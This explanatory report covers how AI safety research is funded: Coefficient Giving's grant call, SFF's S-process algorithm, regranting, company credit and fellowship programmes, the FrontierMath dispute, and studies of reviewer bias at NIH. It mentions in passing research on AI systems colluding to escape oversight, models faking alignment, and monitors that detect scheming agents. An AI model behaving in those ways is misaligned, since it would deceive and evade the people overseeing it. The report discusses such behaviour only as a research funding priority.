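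Conflicts of interest are the largest gap in the table. When Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that grants for AI policy cannot raise the value of their own investments. This rule doesn't cover friendships, former jobs or research collaborations between evaluators and applicants, which are probably more common in a small field.

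### A programme officer's judgement

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed detailed priorities but left most of each decision to the funder's staff. It offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, and more if enough good proposals arrived. Coefficient had a separate call for AI governance.

The call listed 21 research areas. Coefficient marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight, and experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' aims. It held proposals in three others to a higher standard: model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Projects outside the list could still get money, but had lower priority.

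An applicant first sent an expression of interest of up to 300 words. Coefficient expected to reply within two weeks and sometimes asked the applicant to revise and resubmit. If staff were interested, they asked for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Staff could usually settle a small grant in a short video call, but larger ones needed more discussion. Coefficient aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and the money could pay for anything from API credits to a new research institute.

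Suppose two equally able researchers apply to Coefficient. One proposes to test methods for controlling a misbehaving AI agent, which is a starred area, and the other to design a more transparent kind of model, which has the higher bar. The second researcher knows before applying that her odds are worse, and can choose another project or funder. But if Coefficient rejects her, she can't tell from the call whether her proposal would have met the bar for a starred area. The call includes eligibility rules and example projects, but not a scoring scheme or the evaluators' names.

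Coefficient admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", which is unusually candid and gives applicants fair warning. The bias is a sensible precaution, since an evaluator who doesn't know a subject can easily mistake a fashionable proposal for a good one. However, a valuable field in which Coefficient employs no expert could go without money until it hires one.

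The published call covers only a small part of Coefficient's giving. Even if Coefficient paid out the full $40 million in 2025, that would be about a tenth of its $409 million in giving that year. Manifund reports that Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, and outsiders have no list of starred topics for those grants.

Coefficient has since moved more decisions to individual grantmakers. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after their first conversation. Requiring fewer approvals speeds up grants but gives colleagues fewer chances to notice a weak argument or a personal connection. Coefficient names the staff behind some of its largest grants, so outsiders can at least see who recommended them.

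### How the S-process divides money

SFF uses a more formal method, the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve outside evaluators, called recommenders, advised Tallinn. The process has four main steps:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Recommenders then discuss the applicants and revise their estimates.
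2. The donor makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct more money.
3. An algorithm distributes the budget in small steps, typically $1,000. At each step it selects a recommender according to the donor's estimates, and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
4. The donor makes any final changes.

The simplest way to describe falling value is a straight line:

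value of next dollar = value of first dollar × (1 − money already received ÷ sum at which more money is useless)

In an invented example, Ana and Ben advise a donor on granting $300,000. The donor trusts them equally, so they take turns directing $1,000 at a time until each has directed $150,000. One applicant is a lab that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the other is a group that works on the mathematical theory of AI goals. Ana and Ben both value the lab's first dollar at 10 points and think it could use up to $400,000. Ana values the theory group's first dollar at zero. Ben values it at 4 points and thinks the group could use $200,000.

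At first, both recommenders choose the lab. When it has received $240,000, Ben values its next dollar at 10 × (1 − 240 ÷ 400) = 4 points, the same as the theory group's first dollar. Ana keeps giving to the lab, which ends with $270,000, and Ben gives his last $30,000 to the theory group.

Suppose Ben talks to the theory group and now values its first dollar at 20 points instead of 4. This time he funds the theory group first, and begins dividing his money between it and the lab only after it has received about $134,000. The theory group ends with $140,000 and the lab with $160,000, when Ben values another dollar to either at 6 points. His change of mind moved $110,000, although Ana's opinion stayed the same.

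The next table shows what happens if other details change.

| Case | Lab | Theory group |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gives the theory group 4 points | $270,000 | $30,000 |
| Ben gives it 20 points | $160,000 | $140,000 |
| Ben gives it 100 points | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 20 points, but the donor lets Ben direct only $75,000 | $225,000 | $75,000 |
| 20 points, but Ben thinks it can use only $100,000 | $222,000 | $78,000 |
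| 20 points, but the algorithm uses the plain average of Ana's and Ben's values | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Ben gains little by exaggerating. Raising the score from 20 to 100 points moves only another $10,000, because he cannot spend Ana's share. Multiplying all his scores by ten would change nothing, because the algorithm only compares his scores with each other. The donor's trust in Ben can matter much more than Ben's enthusiasm.

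However, applicants have a reason to ask for a lot. If the theory group persuades Ben that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, its grant rises from $78,000 to $140,000, even though he values its first dollar the same. A group that honestly describes modest plans may therefore lose money to one that proposes a larger budget.

The theory group would have received nothing under a rule that required both recommenders to agree. SFF deliberately avoids such a rule. It would rather fund projects that excite at least one recommender than projects that everyone finds acceptable. This makes sense for unusual research, which often has one strong supporter and several sceptics. The risk is that the enthusiastic recommender may be wrong, and the sceptics can only try to persuade that person or object in public.

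### Strong opinions in real rounds

In its 2025 results, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the six on the Main Track. FAR.AI had broader support. Of the $919,000 it was due to receive, $676,000 came from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages all the recommenders' values.

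The averaged recommender accounted for 10 percent of SFF's recommended money in 2025 and 16 percent in the main round of 2026, so broad agreement seems to be gaining some influence. The preferences of particular people still determine where most of the money goes.

SFF also publishes disagreement among its recommenders. In 2025 it put one asterisk beside a grant if one recommender wanted to disown it publicly, and two if at least two did. Its $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio had two asterisks. Readers don't learn who objected or why, but they learn more than they would from a list that showed no disagreement.

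The published budgets were much less informative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created the Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024 for applications that promote those values (*S-Process Tracks*, 2026). It estimated that Freedom Track recommenders would direct $2–4 million in 2025, but they directed $14.0 million. It gave the same estimate for 2026, when they directed $31.2 million. The Main Track directed $13.5 million, within the $10–20 million range given in the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Applicants who used the estimates to decide which recommenders to write for would have been badly misled.

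The donor's trust in each recommender could explain the difference. SFF's announcement of the 2025 results gives totals for each track but not for each recommender, and it omits the donor's estimates of how valuable each recommender's advice was. In the example above, readers would see the two grants but not whether Ben had $75,000 or $150,000 to direct.

People can also override the algorithm. Donors may make grants that the process did not endorse, and in an earlier round the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported a unilateral grant from Tallinn to MIT. In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, did not facilitate some applications that evaluators wanted to fund, according to its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie. He acknowledged that the year's process had caused confusion, delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators".

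The company had also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four of the nine, and three of those were due to receive SFF money in 2025: FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000) and the Center for AI Safety (about $434,000). A panel of experts in a small field will probably include grantees, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but it is a good reason to publish who advised on which grant and who recused themselves.

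The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has become more open about its recommenders, naming six of twelve in 2024, nine of twelve in 2025 and ten of twelve in 2026. It also publishes some near misses. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists grants the algorithm would have recommended with a larger budget, such as an extra $5 million. Other donors can use the list to find promising projects, and some applicants can see that they came close.

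Lightcone Commons adapted the S-process for a larger group of donors in 2026. According to *Lightcone Commons*, donors who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they would pay $200,000 and $100,000 toward a $300,000 grant. This reduces the temptation to wait for someone else to pay. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money directed through them. This pays them for their work but may also make them a little less willing to recommend that a donor keep the money.

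### Regranting in practice

Some funders use regranting, in which they give chosen individuals a budget and each decides alone how to spend it. Manifund lets donors give money to regrantors or directly to projects. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and a grant can go through in days. In the first ten months of 2026, people gave about $7 million to about 167 projects through the platform, an average of about $42,000 per project.

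One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads Manifund's Falcon Fund, which renewed its call in September 2026 with $500,000 to grant. He aims to decide within about a week and mostly offers between $25,000 and $150,000. Applicants know who will decide and can read other proposals, including those not yet funded.

SFF's version is larger. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, or about $20 million in all. A Speculation Grant also guarantees that recommenders in the slower S-process will consider the application. SFF says more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an applicant usually needs one Speculator's support before a recommender will read the proposal. A study of recommenders' choices would miss most of the applicants who failed at this first stage.

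Coefficient delegates some grantmaking to other organisations. In September 2026 it handed BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit it also funds, its programme for people moving into AI safety careers. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, and it decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. Coefficient's staff could hardly investigate so many small requests themselves.

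Regranting gives unusual projects more chances, because an applicant needs to convince only one of many people. But regrantors tend to hear about projects from people they already know, so a group of 40 may not reach that many different communities. A funder could check this by publishing how often each regrantor funds someone they didn't already know.

### Why funders explain so little

Applicants understandably object to being rejected without reasons. Macroscopic, which expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, doesn't respond to most proposals. Coefficient says it will keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. An unexplained rejection from Coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a project is bad, but a researcher with no other feedback may still abandon one.

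In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects and screened out 143. If all 33 winners were among the endorsed, 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Publishing these counts let unsuccessful applicants see how strong the competition was without embarrassing anyone.

Funders have a good argument for not explaining their risky grants publicly. Coefficient has long called its approach hits-based giving, which means supporting projects even though they may well fail, since a few great successes can justify the rest. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, and each has a 10 percent chance of producing $30 million in benefit. The expected benefit is $60 million, but about 18 of the grants will fail. If the funder had to defend each one publicly, its staff might choose safe projects that nobody could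 criticise.

But the funder could publish its 10 percent estimate along with the grant. Readers would then expect most such projects to fail, and after 50 or 100 grants they could check whether about a tenth had succeeded. Without such estimates, outsiders can't tell whether a funder whose projects mostly fail took deliberate risks or chose carelessly.

Another reason to keep evaluations private is that evaluators can be more candid. An evaluator might tell a colleague that a team's leader is disorganised, but would probably write something vaguer for a public page. Some SFF recommenders choose to stay anonymous, perhaps because they expect to work with the applicants later. SFF does allow recommenders to publish their own inputs if they protect other people's anonymity and the applicants' privacy.

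Applicants may want privacy too. A researcher might not want her current employer to know that she is seeking money to leave, and a public rejection could hurt her next application. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving lets applicants say whether it may share their materials with other funders. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the only restriction on taking part is that participants must be trusted to keep information confidential. Privacy is a strong argument against publishing the names of rejected applicants, but a funder could still publish how many it rejected in each research area, or send each applicant a private explanation.

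Some applicants will accept full publicity, as those on Manifund do, but applicants for larger grants may not. Coefficient's average listed grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, more than 40 times Manifund's average for 2026. Manifund's applicants may also be unrepresentative, since people who dislike publicity presumably don't apply there.

Staff time is probably the strongest argument against explaining rejections at Coefficient, the largest funder. Coefficient calls it the main limit on expanding its impact. The recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new member of Coefficient's AI teams would direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $17,000 an hour over 1,800 working hours. Spending 15 minutes on an explanation for each of grantmaking.ai's 548 unsuccessful applicants would take 137 hours, in which such a grantmaker could direct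 about $2.3 million.

Detailed letters would take a lot of time, but a grantmaker could instead choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "outside our subjects", "plan unclear" or "good, but below our bar". At a minute each, 548 replies would take about nine hours. Applicants told that their plan was unclear could then rewrite it, and those told that their project was good but below Coefficient's bar could take the same proposal to another funder.

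## On what terms do AI companies fund and equip outside researchers?

AI companies also support outside researchers with cash, fellowships and free use of their models. They can offer things no foundation can, such as access to an unreleased model. But the company often sells the product that the researcher wants to test, so the terms of its support matter more than those of an ordinary grant.

The table gives the main programmes and their latest published terms.

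| Programme | What it offers | Who can apply | Who selects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | $10 million in total | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals | Not stated | Not found |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers at institutions, research nonprofits | OpenAI; no names | Not found |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Safety and alignment researchers | Anthropic; no names | Not found |
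| Anthropic Fellows Program | Stipend, mentor, about $60,000 of compute | People who may work in the US, UK or Canada | Anthropic | Not found |
| OpenAI's policy grants (2026) | $1 million in cash, up to $1 million in credits | Organisations and individuals | OpenAI | 14 projects announced |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million in total | Depends on the call | Frontier Model Forum since 2025 | Names and projects, no individual sums |
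| UK Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million each | Researchers in many disciplines | UK AI Security Institute | First 60 announced |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | More than $130 million in preparation | No open call found | Foundation; no names | Not found |

Google has paid its academic research awards to universities as unrestricted gifts and named the recipients, so the awards resemble foundation grants more than they do the credit programmes.

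### Company money and who distributes it

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million per project, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

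The grants' favoured subjects included interpretability and ways for weak supervisors to control stronger models, which the Superalignment team also studied. OpenAI disbanded that team about five months after launching the grants. A company's grant programme can lose its internal sponsors within months, even if the grantees still get their money.

OpenAI later committed $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to the UK Alignment Project, a fund it does not run, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI's contribution was about a fifth of that amount.

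OpenAI says it had no influence on the selection, and the timing makes this more plausible. Experts had already reviewed the proposals, so the extra money went to projects further down an existing list. A company giving at that stage could still look at the list before deciding whether to give, and organisers who hope for another donation might consider the donor's preferences next time. UK AISI reports that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the launch in July 2025, so this safeguard did not apply to their money. The fund is now closed to applications, and UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

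The AI Safety Fund has become less independent of the companies behind it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed the money since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum will spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

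Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, and their project titles. They include Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the University of Toronto, for a study of how sanctions regulate groups of AI systems. Together the recipients received more than $5 million, but the announcement doesn't give individual amounts. It describes the selection only as "a rigorous review process". Applications closed in January 2025 and the Forum announced the winners in December, so readers can't tell whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choice.

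The fund is also small compared with what its backers spend. Anthropic alone spent about $10 million on compute and infrastructure every five hours in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI itself chose which projects would receive its policy grants. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that the company picked 14 of more than 400 proposals, judging them on feasibility, cost and responsible implementation. Each project gets an average of about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits. Yonsei University, for example, will use AI to analyse how well South Korea's legislature oversees the government. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

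These grants follow from OpenAI's own policy proposals. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it wants others to test and challenge those proposals as well as build on them. Feasibility and cost are reasonable criteria, but neither would prevent OpenAI from rejecting a grant proposal because it disliked the premise.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could soon give far more than all these programmes together. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation granted about $41 million in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relaying the New York Times, says the foundation then approved $1 billion in commitments within eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

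Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience and would name the recipients soon. The safety of AI models is only one of the programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and would get about $33 million if the money were split equally. At the start of October, the programme's link on the Foundation's home page still led to Zaremba's essay instead of a list of grants.

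The OpenAI Foundation can publish lists of its grant recipients. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026), dated 1 October, names 163 community nonprofits that will share $50 million. They can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. These terms would also be good for safety researchers, especially those who want to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates a conflict of interest that unrestricted grants cannot remove. The stake was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, so a 1 percent fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation $1.67 billion, more than everything it approved in those eight months. A grantee's research could conceivably cause such a fall if it showed that OpenAI's models were unsafe. The Foundation also controls OpenAI and has a charitable mission, so it may well want to know about such dangers. But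 it should publish who decides on safety grants and whether they have a financial interest in OpenAI.

### A thousand dollars of credits

Most researchers who apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic can expect at most $1,000 in API credits. That can pay for many short test questions but little work with AI agents. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day in August 2026, and at that rate $1,000 would last less than two days.

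OpenAI invites applications on subjects such as alignment, fairness, misuse and AI's effects on society, and it especially wants to help researchers with little money. However, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to nonprofits that do research and people currently affiliated with a research organisation, so independent researchers, who often have the least money, don't qualify.

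OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant is genuine. It reviews applications every three months, and accepted applicants then wait four to six weeks for their credits. An applicant who just misses the March review could wait until late July for credits.

Anthropic decides faster but explains less. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says the company reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and supports safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority. It receives thousands of applications a month, reserves the right to reject them "for any reason", and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants. With so many applications and so little money at stake, explaining each rejection would be a poor use of staff time. But the page also omits the number of awards and a list of the high-priority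 topics, which would take very little work to publish.

### How credits differ from cash

A researcher with a cash grant can buy access to several companies' models, rent chips or hire an assistant, while credits can be spent only on the models of the company that gave them. If OpenAI and Anthropic each fund a hundred researchers with credits, there will be many studies of GPT and Claude models and few that compare them with each other or with models from a company that gives no credits.

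API credits also suit some research methods better than others. OpenAI's list of subjects includes how models work "mechanistically", but an API normally returns a model's answers, not its internal activity. A researcher studying a model's inner workings would do better with money to rent chips and run a model whose weights anyone can download.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts researchers in these programmes from its usage policies. This is awkward for red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, because they may look exactly like attackers. OpenAI lists red-teaming as a subject it would like to support, and tells researchers to appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake. Anthropic says its enforcement team will act whenever an account's violations reach its normal thresholds.

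OpenAI credits awarded to researchers expire after a year and cannot be transferred to a new university. If OpenAI suspends a researcher's account partway through a study that involves sending a model requests for dangerous advice, she has to wait for her appeal before she can use her remaining credits. With a cash grant, she could repeat the study on another company's model.

The companies have a good reason for these rules, because people who want dangerous advice would likely try to exploit an automatic exemption for anyone with a research proposal. Anthropic makes exceptions, but applicants must be working closely with an Anthropic employee, who can then start an internal approval process. This probably keeps out impostors, but it also means that two equally careful researchers can have different freedom to test the same model because only one of them knows someone at the company. Anthropic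 suggests its bug bounty programme as an alternative for people who study jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards.

A researcher who needs more credits from OpenAI has to apply again and describe her progress. Grants normally require this, but here she reports to the company whose product she is testing. If her results embarrass the company, she may worry about her next application, even if the reviewers would treat her fairly. A grant of $1,000 in credits creates little dependence, since she could buy the same access herself. Researchers depend much more on companies for access to unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a very small number of testing partners.

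### Fellowships

Fellowships provide far more support than credits but bring researchers closer to the company. Anthropic originally planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and pair them with staff mentors. Granted, a website that lists grants, reports more recent terms of four months with about $60,000 of compute and, for fellows in Britain, a stipend of £2,310 a week, or about £39,000 over 17 weeks.

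According to Signpost News' *Applications Open for Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, Anthropic looks for fellows with research potential and the ability to carry out a project, and does not require publications or AI safety experience. This could bring in people whom a grantmaker would reject for lack of a track record. But a fellow who depends on an Anthropic mentor will probably choose a question that the mentor finds interesting, so the programme is better at training researchers than at producing independent criticism. OpenAI's similar Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

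### How METR manages its dependence

METR needs access that only AI companies can give. To limit its dependence on them, it accepts free tokens from the companies but no money. Its funding comes mainly from donations, plus a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR's rule on individual donors has become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It is probably giving up a lot of money, because thousands of those employees hold valuable shares and many of them care about AI safety.

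Free tokens are harder to refuse, because a nonprofit that paid full price to test every new model could afford fewer tests. Barnes acknowledged that free access gives METR conflicting incentives, and METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove.

METR also labels each risk assessment by whether a company took part. Of the 22 on METR's list, 19 are labeled "Partnership". The other three, labeled "No company involvement", cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR's choice of donors protects its income, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to assess closed models. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had no formal agreements that guaranteed access. Its 2026 arrangement with Anthropic gives it much more access, but this still depends on the company's consent.

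### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over company funding concerned FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Professional mathematicians had written its problems, which were new and unpublished, and leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, and Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

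Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for their work. Some might have refused, or asked for different terms, if they had known that a company would use their problems to measure its own models. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, which raised the suspicion that it had trained o3 on them.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The explanation is plausible, but it shows how much control Epoch had given OpenAI. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but a verbal promise is weak protection when the client announces a record score on the test.

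Epoch then published more of the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do better on the other 250 than on the 50. However, 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the 90 percent margin of error on the difference is:

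margin = 1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 11 percentage points

The held-out set could therefore expose a model that scored 45 percent on one set and 20 percent on the other, but probably not one that scored 26 and 20.

Epoch AI's *Funders* now also lists the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch receives, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. But a commissioned benchmark is a sale, so a list of donations might not include it. Since Epoch also estimates how much compute OpenAI and its rivals have, it should list its commercial clients alongside its donors.

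### What companies could copy from public programmes

Governments also give researchers computing power. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers time on public supercomputers and resources donated by companies. The pilot publishes its eligibility rules and review criteria in its calls for proposals, and lists the chosen projects on its website with their lead researchers, institutions and allocated resources. In Britain, researchers can apply for time on the AI Research Resource through public calls with stated criteria. The resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

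Public programmes have their own drawbacks. Governments can change their priorities, formal applications take time, and supercomputer time doesn't give researchers access to unreleased commercial models. But rejected NAIRR applicants can see which projects won and compare them with the published criteria, whereas applicants whom Anthropic rejects for credits can do neither.

AI companies could adopt much of this at little expense. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many applications they received and approved in each subject, and list the recipients who agree to be named. They could let an outside body choose the recipients of larger awards, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project. The Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and basic science, will do this with money from both companies. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports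 that the foundation will administer a joint $15 million programme to help mathematicians study results produced by AI, and will award part of the money through an open call.

Red-teamers need protection from account suspension, which a list of awards would not provide. OpenAI and Anthropic could check a researcher's identity, approve a described set of tests in advance, and answer any appeal within a fixed number of days. Anthropic already has an internal process for approving exemptions, and it could let outsiders apply without first finding a collaborator on its staff.

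## What do studies of science funding show about bias in discretionary awards?

AI companies and safety funders release too little about the requests they reject for anyone to test their decisions properly for bias. Medical funders keep better records. Researchers have studied both rejected and successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and have run experiments in which many reviewers judged the same proposals. They found that bias can arise unintentionally, and that the reviewers with the most reason to favour a project often understand it best.

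### How bias arises without intent

An evaluator usually knows her own field best, so she can see why a small question there matters, while a similar question in another field may look like a detail. Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) quotes an NIH reviewer who says that if he believes the most interesting area is neurotoxicology, his own speciality, he will think that applicants who work on something else aren't doing interesting science.

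Such preferences are hard to notice when the criteria are vague. In the years Li studied, NIH reviewers judged significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment, which all leave room for taste. Two reviewers can find the same faults in a proposal and disagree about how much they matter. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a researcher who studied NIH reviewers as saying there was "no consistency in how different people translate the number of weaknesses into a score". A reviewer can therefore forgive more faults in proposals from her own field without breaking any rule.

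*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, so a funder that wrongly rejects a good project may never see the result it missed.

In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, the economist Danielle Li points out that researchers who expect NIH to be biased against their field may put less work into their research and applications. The funder then receives fewer and weaker proposals from that field, which makes its low opinion of the field seem justified.

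### Why a list of winners is not enough

Suppose a medical funder makes 24 grants in cell biology and 6 in public health. The table gives three invented histories that lead to the same list of winners. Each entry gives the number for cell biology first.

| History | Applications | Good applications | Grants | Share of good applications funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people apply in public health | 120 and 30 | 48 and 12 | 24 and 6 | 50% and 50% |
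| Public health proposals are weaker | 75 and 75 | 48 and 12 | 24 and 6 | 50% and 50% |
| Reviewers favour cell biology | 75 and 75 | 30 and 30 | 24 and 6 | 80% and 20% |

Counting the applications can identify the top row, but only an independent measure of merit can separate the other two.

Merit is especially hard to measure for projects that got no money. Li could estimate it because applicants for large NIH grants often propose work they have nearly finished, and publish it whether or not they win. She matched the titles of applications with articles the same applicants published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted the articles' citations. Citations are an imperfect measure, since articles in crowded fields get more citations than those in small ones, but they let her compare funded and unfunded applications.

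### Do reviewers agree about merit?

An evaluator's bias is harder to spot when other experts disagree about which proposals are good. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process and had different reviewers judge the same applications. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research in it.

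*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Panel members had persuaded each other, but another panel would have reached different conclusions, so consensus in one committee is weak evidence that a proposal is good.

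Agreement is better in some larger datasets. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75 for "good". Agreement may have been lower in the NIH experiment partly because the proposals were all strong, as the title of Hamilton's article implies, so there were smaller differences for reviewers to agree on.

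In Norway, reviewers' stable habits, such as always scoring harshly, explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement. Far more came from the application being reviewed or remained unexplained. This can fit with Pier and colleagues' result, because a reviewer who is neither harsh nor generous overall may still react in her own way to each proposal. It also means a funder would gain little by finding and dismissing a few bad reviewers.

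Using several reviewers helps more. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At one Norwegian funder, *r* was 0.29. The average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.55, and the funder would need eight reviewers to reach 0.75.

Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 percent of cases for poor applications, but in only 33 to 35 percent for top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

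Scores also predict results poorly near the cutoff, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. One study of 130,000 NIH grants found that those with a score one standard deviation worse received 15 percent fewer citations. But a reanalysis found that this depended on the top 2 percent of scores. Between the top 2 and the top 20 percent, where the NIH cutoff usually falls, the better-scored of two projects would be the more successful one about 54 times in 100, barely better than chance. Even the top 2 percent may have done better partly because already famous scientists tend to collect more citations.

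Disagreement among experts makes bias easier to hide. When they disagree about almost every good proposal, an evaluator who rejects one for a bad reason can easily find a colleague who would honestly have rejected it too. Disagreement is not itself bias, since random errors favour no field in the long run.

### Insiders are biased and better informed

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) is the most useful study for judging conflicts of interest. Li found that removing reviewers who work closely with an applicant's ideas would probably make a funder's decisions slightly worse.

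The 2013 draft of the study covers almost 100,000 NIH applications and counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited that person's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would confuse favouritism with quality. NIH committees have "permanent" members, who serve four years, and temporary members, who are similarly qualified but less influential. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

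Each additional permanent review panel member who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, so a 20 percent chance would become about 20.6 percent. Improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation had an equally large effect. But reviewers who worked in the applicant's area were also better at recognising good work. The link between quality and funding was more than 50 percent stronger for applicants with at least one such permanent member on the panel.

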